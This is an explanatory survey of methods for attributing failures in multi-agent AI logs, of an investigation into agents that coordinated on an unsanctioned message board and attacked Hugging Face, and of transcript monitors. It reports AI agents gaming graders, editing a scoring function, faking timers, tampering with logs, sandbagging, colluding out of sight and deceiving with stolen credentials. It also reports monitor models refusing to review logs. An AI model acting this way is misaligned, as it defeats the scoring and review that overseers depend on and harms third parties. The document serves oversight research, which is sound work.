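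Zhang, Yin and colleagues then compared three ways of prompting a language model. The first gives the model the whole log at once. The second shows it one step at a time and stops at the first step the model judges mistaken. The third has the model choose which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. The table shows GPT-4o's results, in percent, when it did not have the correct answer to the original question.

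| Method | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the short logs, every method found the right step less often than random guessing would. Giving the model the correct answer helped, raising the step-by-step method's accuracy on those logs to 25.5 percent. The paper's headline figures, 53.5 percent for agents and 14.2 percent for steps, come from different methods and are averages over both kinds of log, with and without the answer. Reading the whole log worked best for naming agents, probably because it shows how they all behaved. Reading step by step worked best for naming steps, since the model did not have to find one detail in a long text.

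On the longest logs, every method's step accuracy was close to zero. But across the Magentic-One logs as a whole, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though most of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

Who&When covers only part of what an oversight agent would have to explain. Its agents were cooperating, and someone already knew their final answer was wrong. The five charger sellers do not share a task, and nothing has failed from their point of view.

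### Linking the steps

A log lists steps in chronological order, and related steps are often far apart. Some methods turn the log into a graph that links two steps if the later one depends on the earlier. Some of these methods use a language model to infer the links. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) instead uses fixed rules, which link two steps if one agent hands work to another or if the same distinctive number, identifier or quotation appears in both.

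CoLFA then works backwards from the final answer. In the charger example, the Checker wrote the last step, so CoLFA would keep all of the Checker's steps, h4 and h6. The Planner was the last other agent to act, so CoLFA would also keep h3 and h5, the Planner's steps that link to the Checker's. It would then add any step by another agent that links directly to these, which brings in h2, and drop h1. A language model reads the remaining steps in detail, along with an outline of the whole log, and chooses one of those steps.

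Dropping one step of six shortens a log only slightly, but longer logs shrink more. On the multi-agent logs of LongRCA, a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps, the selected material was 40 percent as long as the full logs. The selection also seems to help the model reason. When Luo and colleagues gave two models the full Who&When logs instead of the selected material, with the same instructions, step accuracy fell by 7.6 points for each.

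These links show only that two steps share content, not that one caused the other. The rules can also miss an omission, because if an agent leaves a detail out of its message, like the departure city in the flight booking described earlier, there is no shared text to link. If CoLFA drops the decisive step, the model cannot choose it.

### Changing a step and replaying

A more direct method is to actually make the hypothetical correction in the definition. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgenTracer* to label failed runs automatically. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the log, any error messages and the correct answer. It proposes a small correction to the first step, and the agents continue from there. If they still fail, the model restores the original step and corrects the next one. The decisive step is the first one whose correction leads to success.

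In the charger example, the model would first try to improve h1. The Planner's request was reasonable, so a suitably small change should not affect the outcome. At h2, it would replace the discontinued charger with the current one. The Checker would find that the figures matched the invoices, the group would answer correctly, and the search would stop with the Researcher.

The correction at h1 is the weak point. A model with access to the answer might rewrite the Planner's request to specify the exact charger, which would also prevent the failure. The procedure would attribute the failure to the Planner, even though its original request was ordinary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instruct the model to fix only the local error and not to reveal the solution, but the labels still depend on how well it follows that instruction. The procedure also replays each correction only once, so the label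 can depend on chance.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles randomness by having the agent take the same step repeatedly under its usual policy and measuring how the distribution of outcomes changes. Suppose the charger group succeeds in 16 of 20 reruns from h2, because the Researcher normally looks up the right model, but in only 2 of 20 reruns from h5, because the Planner nearly always explains discrepancies away. By this measure, h2 matters far more. Yet the Planner's habit is more likely to cause the next failure, and it scores low because the Planner usually repeats it when h5 is rerun. A developer would therefore want to try a corrected h5 as well.

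So far, *Causal Agent Replay* has validated its method only on artificial cases with a known cause. Like AXIS, the method also requires a working copy of the agents and their surroundings, which is hard to create when an agent has already sent a payment or an email.

### Training a model to find the step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used replay to produce training data, so that the finished model would need only the log. They also took successful runs and corrupted one step in each. If the group then failed, the researchers knew that the corrupted step was the error. Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent systems.

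They used these to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning. For each log, the model produces several answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer in the required format earns

reward = 0.5 × (closeness to the right step) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent is right, otherwise 0)

Closeness is e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance in steps from the right answer. It equals 1 for the right step, 0.61 for a neighbouring step and 0.14 for a step two away. In the charger example, "Researcher, h2" would score 1, "Planner, h3" about 0.30 and "Checker, h4" about 0.07. Partial credit lets the model learn from nearly right answers, but it also rewards naming the wrong agent at a neighbouring step.

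Without access to the correct answers, the trained model, AgenTracer-8B, reached a step accuracy of 37.3 percent on the short Who&When logs and 20.7 percent on the long ones. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8 and 19.0 percent. AgenTracer-8B's lead on the long logs is one log out of 58, so the results are better evidence that a small model can match a large one than that it can beat one.

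Zhang, Wang and colleagues also gave AgenTracer's diagnoses to three multi-agent systems that had failed, and let them try again. Performance improved by 4.8 to 14.2 percent, whereas feedback from a well-known self-correction method sometimes made it worse. This suggests the diagnoses were useful, although a diagnosis can help without identifying the true cause of a failure.

### Results in 2026

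Step accuracy on Who&When has risen greatly since 2025. The table shows some of the best results in percent, with GPT-4o's step-by-step result for comparison. RAFFLES is a method that analyses a log in several rounds.

| Method and model | Short logs, step | Long logs, step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 25.5 | 7.0 | Zhang, Yin and colleagues |
| AgenTracer-8B | 42.9 | 20.7 | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
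| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8 | 29.3 | Luo and colleagues |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4 | 32.8 | Luo and colleagues |
| RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.6 | 36.2 | Luo and colleagues |
| Direct prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Direct prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 | Zheng and colleagues |

In the first five rows, the method also had the correct answer to the original question. Luo and colleagues ran eleven methods on all 184 logs under one setup, so their figures can be compared with one another. CoLFA had the best overall step accuracy, 46.7 percent with GLM-5.3-Flash, but it beat the runner-up by only four logs. Its clearer advantage was that it used about a third as much text.

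The last two rows do not belong in the same ranking. Zheng and colleagues define the task with the log as the only input, and their percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short and 28 long logs, about half of the data. One more or one fewer correct answer on the long logs would change the score for that group by 3.6 points. The labels have also been public since 2025, so recent models may have seen them in training.

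Prompting still matters with newer models. When Luo and colleagues simply gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log, it found the right step in 2 of the 58 long logs. With a prompt that guided its reasoning, it found the right step in 17. On LongRCA, where the methods did not receive the correct answers, CoLFA's best step accuracy was 23.6 percent.

Accuracy can be much higher on the easier problem of finding errors that researchers inserted. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and fragments of words in them. It found the right step 90.9 percent of the time on Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 6,257 such failures, and 27.1 percent of the time on TraceElephant, a set of 218 natural failures. Part of this gap comes from length, because the natural logs have about 27 candidate steps each and the artificial ones about six. But the program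 still reached 86.8 percent on the artificial failures when Duan and colleagues hid the content words. It could hardly have relied on the steps' meaning without those words, so the inserted steps probably differ in style from the steps around them.

### When several steps are to blame

All these scores assume that each failure has one right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues argue that many failures have several. In the charger example, one expert might blame h2, where the wrong figures entered. Another might blame h5, because the Planner had been warned. A third might add h6, because the Checker had the invoices and gave in.

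To measure such differences, they had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs and explain what the agent should have done. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16 percent were marked by all three, 28 percent by two and 56 percent by only one. This substantial disagreement doesn't directly undermine the Who&When labels, because the Who&When annotators looked for the earliest decisive error, and two people can agree on that error while disagreeing about whether a later step contributed.

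Researchers could defend choosing the earliest error as a convention that gives them a definite target without denying that later errors matter. This works if people agree on which actions were mistakes, but sometimes they don't. For example, one expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another considers it acceptable to begin by writing code.

Replay can settle part of the dispute, because whether a correction changes the outcome does not depend on the expert's judgment. Replay may also show that the failure required several errors together. The charger group failed only because the Researcher made a mistake and the Planner dismissed the warning. *Causal Agent Replay* divides responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages how much each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. Here, the failure occurs only when the second error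 is added, whichever error that is, so each receives half the responsibility. Replay cannot determine whether the Planner had a duty to investigate.

Attribution can also identify more than one step. A study by In and colleagues ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them, runs a language model several times to produce a similar ranking, and compares the two on a scale from 0 to 1. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 on the long logs and 0.79 on the short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies raised these scores to as much as 0.50 and 0.82. Another method, conformal attribution, returns a region of the log that is calibrated to contain the error at a chosen rate.

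The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at this task than they are. That is partly right, because a model that names h5 deserves some credit. But a ranking score gives partial credit, so it can't be compared with step accuracy. A score of 0.44 on the long logs also means that many important steps are still misplaced. For someone who has to repair the group, a ranked list with reasons is probably more useful than a single name, if the list is short.

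### What a model's internal activations contain

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at attribution because they lack the information they need or because they don't use it when they answer. They studied seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model reads a log, it represents each step as a long list of numbers, called activations. For each model, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores each step by a weighted sum of these numbers, to distinguish decisive steps from the rest. On a new log, the probe's prediction is the step with the highest score.

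The probes found the right step in 37 to 48 percent of the short logs, while the best prompt for each model found it in 11 to 24 percent. On the long logs, the probes found it in 18 to 29 percent and the best prompts in 4 to 18 percent. The probe beat every prompt for all seven models on both kinds of log. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

They then tried to close the gap with grafting, a technique that changes the model's computation through its attention heads, the small components that determine which earlier text influences the next word. They selected heads that tended to focus on the decisive step and used these heads' majority choice to adjust other heads that strongly influence the written answer. Finding the heads required labelled logs, but applying the change to a new log did not. Step accuracy was higher than with the best prompt for every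 model, reaching 22 to 38 percent on the short logs and 11 to 29 percent on the long ones. Agent accuracy sometimes fell. For the largest Qwen model on the long logs, it dropped from 64 percent with the best prompt to 32 percent.

The experiment shows that the activations contain useful information, but "knows" may be too strong a word. Unlike the prompted models, the probes learned from labelled logs, so they could succeed by picking up regularities in the benchmark, such as the kinds of message in which errors tend to occur. RecordRoute provides a rough check, because it also learns from labels but uses no language model. On the 126 short Who&When logs, it ranked the right step first 37 percent of the time, matching the weakest probes. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be visible in the wording of the steps.

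Methods that learn from labels also have trouble with unfamiliar groups. Duan and colleagues tested their program on logs of artificial failures from agent frameworks they had left out of its training. Overall, it found the right step in 49.0 percent of these logs, while always choosing the last step would have succeeded in 49.4 percent.

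## Errors and bias in an oversight agent's reports

The longest logs in Who&When come from a team of only five agents. In the summer of 2026, three investigators had to work out what more than a thousand agents had done over several days, and they had other AI agents do most of the reading. Their detailed published account of what went wrong with this method shows what errors oversight agents make when they report on a real group.

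### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into that way, and many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a store of software packages that they all used.

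Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. The agents put much of their joint effort into fooling the program they expected to score them. About 700 of them also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and 5 percent ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

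Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as about 10,000 typical novels. Even if the three investigators had divided the transcripts equally, each would have had to read the equivalent of more than 500 novels a day.

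### How the analysis agents read the record

Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to "analysis agents" that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. An analysis agent often managed a large tree of subagents, because no single agent could take in more than a tiny fraction of the record. The investigators estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

The investigators ran twelve sweeps over all the transcripts, each looking for a particular behaviour, such as an agent trying to warn people about the hacking. In each sweep, Sol read every transcript one context window at a time. A context window is the stretch of text that a model can take in at once. For each window, Sol listed the passages that best showed the behaviour, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated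 passages and a random selection of the rest. It searched some of the transcripts for context, sometimes sending a subagent to read one in full, and wrote a report on how common and serious the behaviour was.

Sol had selected the evidence twice and summarised it at least once by the time a finding reached a person. The resulting reports came to well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues found them hard to understand and say they often did not highlight the most important findings.

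The investigators read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually chosen those parts. They could check some results more rigorously by calculation. For example, the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the analysis agents helped write a program that estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time. To test the program, the investigators hid known times and compared them with its estimates. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

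To measure how complete the record was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages and probably identified the right agent for six more.

Claims about motive had no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to reveal how the scoring worked. In support, analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged the reasons each one expressed. They tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in task solutions or other agents' records, and judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60. The investigators did not have time to inspect these tags carefully and believe the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

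Strategy reports contain claims like this, and this one depends heavily on one model's reading of the transcripts. The investigators also couldn't run the faithfulness tests described earlier, which change a supposed cause and replay the situation, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

### Errors that nobody caught

Wijk and colleagues list three limitations of relying on analysis agents. The first is that the agents make mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure it prepared for a draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third wrote about an agent that had agreed, under pressure from others, to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. The account doesn't make clear whether the analysis agent had confirmed that the experiment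 took place.

The sweeps also made mistakes. The sweep for agents that considered alerting people returned ten passages, and the investigators count between three and six of them as real examples, a precision of 30 to 60 percent. The false positives were easy to correct because a person could read all ten passages. Missed cases are harder to correct because someone would have to find them in the parts of the record that no one has read.

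Some results depended on how the investigators worded the question. At least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their records, according to one sweep. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring. Both figures may be correct answers to different questions, but readers who saw only one would view the group differently depending on which one it was.

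Gaps in the data made mistakes harder to notice. The investigators often saw the word "PHASEONE" on the message board and at first thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Until then, they had about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. An analysis agent could summarise those transcripts without error and still leave out the most important coordinator.

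In a post about the investigation, Greenblatt writes that the team understood the broad structure of the agents' projects only on that last visit, and much of it only on the final day. Wijk and colleagues expect that the published report still contains errors they missed. They also believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They did not test this, but most of the errors they describe are basic.

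### Bias in selection and tone

A report can mislead through what it includes and how it describes events, even if it contains no false statements. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In their clearest example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, and described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent's report did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

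The investigators then had another analysis agent review the case. It said the first account may have overstated the concern, because the attacker had obtained approval from "the board" and perhaps, as far as it knew, from the code's owner. "The board" was the unsanctioned message board, where hundreds of other agents were taking part in the same attack. Albergotti compares this to going easy on a bank robber because the other robbers had agreed to the job.

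A charitable reading is sometimes correct. Another agent in the incident considered loading some code a different way because it would look "less suspicious". An analysis agent pointed out that the surrounding text was about an automated filter that rejected malicious-looking web addresses, so the agent it was analyzing may not have had a person in mind. If so, it would have been a mistake to treat the phrase as evidence of an attempt to deceive people. An oversight agent has to report the context in both cases, which is difficult because the context includes an attacker's own account of events.

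Wijk and colleagues worry that the reports may have presented the agents' reasoning and deception too charitably, and may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Both biases could come from summaries that repeat the agents' own view of themselves. An agent that believes it is helping a great collective project will describe its motives as generous and its work as important.

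This matters most for the more reassuring conclusions. According to the sweeps, agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about evading people. There is some support for this, since some of OpenAI's researchers had the same impression and OpenAI's ongoing dedicated monitoring had found nothing notable by then. But a lenient reviewer would report little deception even if there had been a lot, so the absence of strong examples is weaker evidence than it would be from a reviewer with a known error rate.

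### Possible deception

The analysis agents could also have misled the investigators on purpose. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, and in the stolen-credentials case they found no evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately played down the deception. However, they are not confident that they would have detected a lie, and they consider their method vulnerable to one.

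They give two reasons for concern. First, the investigators were relying on Sol, and agents that ran on Sol had cooperated extensively in the incident, knowing that the activity was unwanted. Second, reading the transcripts might have put the idea of colluding with other agents into the analysis agents' context. However, Greenblatt says that the team had no strong reason to expect Sol to sabotage the investigation.

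Random mistakes, consistent bias and deliberate deception call for different checks. Repeating the work tends to reveal random mistakes. It will not reveal a consistent bias if the same model repeats the work, as the second opinion on the stolen credentials shows. Deliberate deception is even harder to detect, because a deceptive agent could report accurately wherever it expected a check.

### Whether models are lenient towards their own kind

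The investigation can't establish that the stolen-credentials case is an example of self-preference, the tendency of a model to judge its own work, or that of its copies, more favourably than the work of others. Most of the agents in the incident ran on a different model from Sol, though one from the same company. Sol may adopt the perspective of any text it reads, whoever wrote it. The analysis that Wijk and colleagues describe used only OpenAI models, so it includes no comparison with an outside reviewer.

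A test would need transcripts from several models in which people had already identified the misconduct. Sol and a model from another developer would both review all of them, and the tester would record the share of real cases that each one missed or excused. Sol's leniency towards its own kind would then be:

(Sol's miss rate on Sol's transcripts − Sol's miss rate on other transcripts) − (the outside model's miss rate on Sol's transcripts − its miss rate on other transcripts)

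Suppose Sol misses 30 percent of misconduct cases in its own transcripts and 20 percent elsewhere, while the outside model misses 25 percent and 20 percent. Sol's gap is 10 percentage points and the outside model's is 5, so the estimated bias is the difference, 5 points. Without the subtraction, the bias would seem twice as large, because misconduct in Sol's transcripts is harder for both models to spot. The formula assumes that the outside model has no bias for or against Sol.

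The tester could also separate self-preference from a general tendency to adopt the writer's view by rewriting each transcript as a neutral list of actions, without the agent's justifications, and having the same models review it again. If misses fell equally regardless of which model wrote the transcript, the justifications were probably persuading the reviewer, and switching to another developer's model might help very little. A real oversight agent couldn't simply ignore the chain of thought, but it could judge the actions before reading the reasons.

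An oversight agent built on a similar model may, however, be better at understanding the messages of the agents it monitors. Messages on the board were so compressed that the investigators often couldn't understand them in isolation, yet other agents seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, a copy could be better at interpreting messages but worse at judging behaviour, and it would make sense to have one model explain what a message means and another decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

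### Quotations, second opinions and samples

Despite these problems, Wijk and colleagues say that without AI help, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They also think better prompting could partly fix many of the problems, and their own results improved somewhat as they adjusted their prompts. Greenblatt, however, thinks the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than models' ability to help investigate them. This is one experienced investigator's impression, and the incident is only one data point for it.

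One remedy is to require quoted evidence for every claim. Greenblatt says the team tried to get the analysis agents to write out their arguments, with evidence, clearly enough for people to check. Requiring quotes should expose invented facts, such as the made-up differences between datasets, because a simple text search can show whether a quoted passage exists. It also makes each check faster.

Quotations are less effective against bias. An analysis agent could repeat the attacker's cover story by quoting the label "temporary network diagnostics" exactly. The reader also needs the passage that shows the credentials were stolen, and must rely on the analysis agent to include it. Quotations also can't prove a negative claim, such as the finding that no agent alerted a person, and they help only readers who are allowed to see them. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts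 from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, so it paraphrases others.

A second model from another developer would be a better safeguard against shared bias than a second copy of Sol, but its value depends on whether the two models miss different things. If each misses 20 percent of serious incidents, only 4 percent escape both when their misses are unrelated, but 20 percent do when they miss the same ones. Models from different companies can share blind spots, particularly when the attacker's explanation is persuasive. OpenAI also might not want a competitor's model to read its agents' raw reasoning, given how few excerpts it was willing to publish.

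People can estimate the reports' error rate by checking a random sample of claims. The sample must be random because passages chosen by the analysis agents may be the ones they understood best. If people check 100 random claims and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3 percent. This would take 50 hours at half an hour per claim, which is about how long the Who&When labellers needed for each of their much shorter logs. Three people working eight-hour days for six days have 144 hours, so they could do this check, but it would take about a third of their time.

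Sampling is much less useful for finding rare events. Suppose 5 of the 1,300 transcripts contain an agent that considers alerting people. Someone who reads 30 transcripts at random has about an 89 percent chance of missing all 5. On their first visit, the investigators ran their sweeps on only 10 to 30 transcripts, which was enough to find common behaviour but not to rule out uncommon behaviour. People therefore have to rely on the model to search for rare events, even if they can verify what it finds.

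People who read the record also notice things they didn't think to ask about. Sloan, in *digital pantograph*, argues that a language model given documents and questions only answers the questions, whereas a person who reads the documents comes away with new ones. The investigation partly supports him. No one asked early on who PHASEONE was, because everyone took it for a project stage. But the investigators once had an analysis agent search all the transcripts for anything interesting, and although many of its claims did not hold up when checked, it found some useful examples of conflict between agents. An open-ended search may therefore work as a source of leads, provided people don't treat the leads as findings.

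### Logs outside the agents' reach

These remedies all depend on a sound record. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar argues that logs should be kept outside the part of the system that an agent can write to. Something independent of the agent should record them, and the logging system should let new entries be added but not let anyone change old ones.

The incident allows a rough comparison of protected and unprotected records. Agents often edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI had recorded those by a different mechanism. The message board was less secure because it was in a system the agents were using. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages there, and never saw one succeed. But agents had gained administrator rights over that system by July 19, and OpenAI copied the board's contents a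 day later, so the investigators consider later changes unlikely but can't rule them out.

A separately stored record can still be inaccurate or incomplete. Agents had altered small parts of at least 7 percent of the transcripts, so investigators need to check the record as well as the reports about it. The transcripts also had gaps that were not caused by tampering, and captured only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

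Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, would rely less on AI reviewers in general. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports his objection that a malicious agent may try to trick another AI if it suspects that AI is watching. This worry is more than theoretical, since the agents in the incident put great effort into misleading a model that they believed would read their transcripts and grade them. OpenAI had not actually set up that check.

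Willison prefers detailed logs of what an agent does, which people can process with ordinary software. Inc. Russia, reporting the same remarks, specifies logs of network activity, meaning the connections an agent's computer makes to other computers. Such a log records that a connection took place, whatever the agent claims. The software that reads the log follows fixed rules, so a persuasive justification can't change the result. In July, Willison (2026) wrote on his site that he was puzzled OpenAI hadn't noticed how thoroughly an agent had breached the test environment. He relayed a possible explanation from the developer Martin Alderson, that OpenAI was probably running a huge number of benchmarks at the same time.

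For this incident, the case for basic network monitoring is strong. A program doesn't need to understand an agent's motives to detect that a computer meant for isolated tests is connecting to Hugging Face. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that known control methods would have prevented the attack, but argues that controlling increasingly capable agents is an unsolved problem and that decades-old security methods will not be enough to solve it.

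The main reply to Willison is that someone still has to interpret the logs, and Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, ask who will read them all. Ordinary software could do part of this work for the message board. The system containing the board held about 20 million files and folders. The agents began their messages with the same two letters, so once people had noticed this convention, a simple text search could separate 1.2 million relevant entries from the rest. Fixed rules could then sort many of these into files, questions and results. But the rules could not show why one agent was urging another to sacrifice its task, because that depended on what both agents had read and reasoned beforehand.

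Network logs have the same limit. In the charger market, a log could show that seller B's agent looked up A's price just before raising its own, but not why.

Ordinary software can catch some of an oversight agent's mistakes by checking its reports against a log, without interpreting anything. If the oversight agent reports that a monitored agent never left the test environment, but the log lists that agent's connections to an outside server, the report is wrong, however well it explains the agent's motives.

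## Deciding when to raise an alert

The score behind an alert often comes from a language model that reads a transcript and rates how strongly it suggests misbehaviour, for example from 0 to 10. The operator has to choose a threshold score for raising an alert. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that frontier AI companies already use AI monitors to flag suspicious transcripts of their internal agents. Human reviewers judge the flagged transcripts and decide how to respond.

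### From scores to alerts

Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless ones. Each threshold therefore gives a different pair of true-positive and false-positive rates. Researchers often plot these pairs as a curve and report the area under it, known as AUROC. This area is the probability that a random transcript with misbehaviour scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

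AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it doesn't tell reviewers how many of their alerts will be real. That also depends on the base rate. If b is the base rate, the real alerts make up a share b × TPR of all transcripts, where TPR is the true-positive rate. The false alerts make up a share (1 − b) × FPR, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Precision is the real alerts divided by all alerts:

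precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Suppose a monitor with a true-positive rate of 98 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent reads 10,000 transcripts. If 1 percent contain misbehaviour, the monitor flags 98 of the 100 real cases and 495 of the 9,900 harmless transcripts. Only 98 of the 593 alerts are correct, a precision of about 17 percent. The table shows the same monitor at three base rates.

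| Base rate | Real cases | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

Catching the remaining 2 percent of misbehaviour cases would barely change these figures, because the false alerts come from the large number of harmless transcripts. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision at the 1 percent base rate from 17 to 28 percent. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 percent for half the alerts to be real, or to about 0.1 percent if only one transcript in a thousand contains misbehaviour.

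Even so, a precision of 17 percent can save a lot of work. A reviewer who reads the 593 flagged transcripts finds 98 of the 100 real cases, while 593 transcripts chosen at random would contain about six.

Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes a detector that looks for people using AI agents for cyber attacks or other unauthorised activity. Its precision was low. Staff at the data company reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in internal data and confirmed 21, or 3.4 percent. Another 561 were authorised engineering and security work, and the remaining 28 were possible cases or needed more context. Many false alerts came from work that resembles an attack, such as testing the company's defences or checking who has permission to use a system.

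### Tests on METR's transcripts

Researchers need transcripts labelled by people to measure a monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. The two main kinds of misbehaviour it covers are reward hacking, where an agent tries to get a good score by ignoring or bypassing the task's rules, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does worse than it could.

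METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking by looking for abnormal scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and people reviewed each case. It found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, so it mostly had to create them by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them or otherwise hold back. The agent's chain of thought often mentioned these instructions, so METR had another model edit out the mentions. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

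Reviewers confirmed that 1,014 other transcripts were harmless, and METR used only reviewed transcripts to test its monitors. The proportions in MALT don't measure how common misbehaviour is, because METR searched for the examples of reward hacking and produced most of the sandbagging examples itself.

The monitors were language models with a simple prompt. A program split each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk so that each one included the task. The monitor gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5 percent during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87 percent of the reward hacking and 78 percent of the sandbagging.

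Hiding the agents' chains of thought made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, though few of the reward hacking cases had a visible chain of thought to begin with. An agent that cheats on a programming task usually leaves evidence in its code, whereas a deliberate mistake can look just like an honest one. METR warns that real sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a single transcript, and that finding it may require comparing a model's performance across many tasks.

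Some of the misses were surprisingly basic. One agent was asked to make a program run faster. It instead changed the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the true time, and described this in a code comment as a "performance trick". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers and gave the transcript a score of 0, so no useful threshold could have caught this case.

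METR also found that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, although GPT-5 did so more often than the others. If nearly every transcript scores 0 or 10, lowering the threshold from 8 to 3 changes almost nothing, so an operator can't use it to get fewer misses in exchange for more false alerts.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable. If a monitoring program treats a missing score as zero, it would record a transcript that the model refused to review as harmless.

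At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives 98 percent for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71 to 81 percent for sandbagging.

All the models caught one agent that was supposed to build a system for solving a programming problem. The agent, OpenAI's o3, noticed that it shared a software library with the grading program and edited the function that judged its answers, so that every answer would pass. It wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would "believe every submission is correct". The models missed some less obvious cases.

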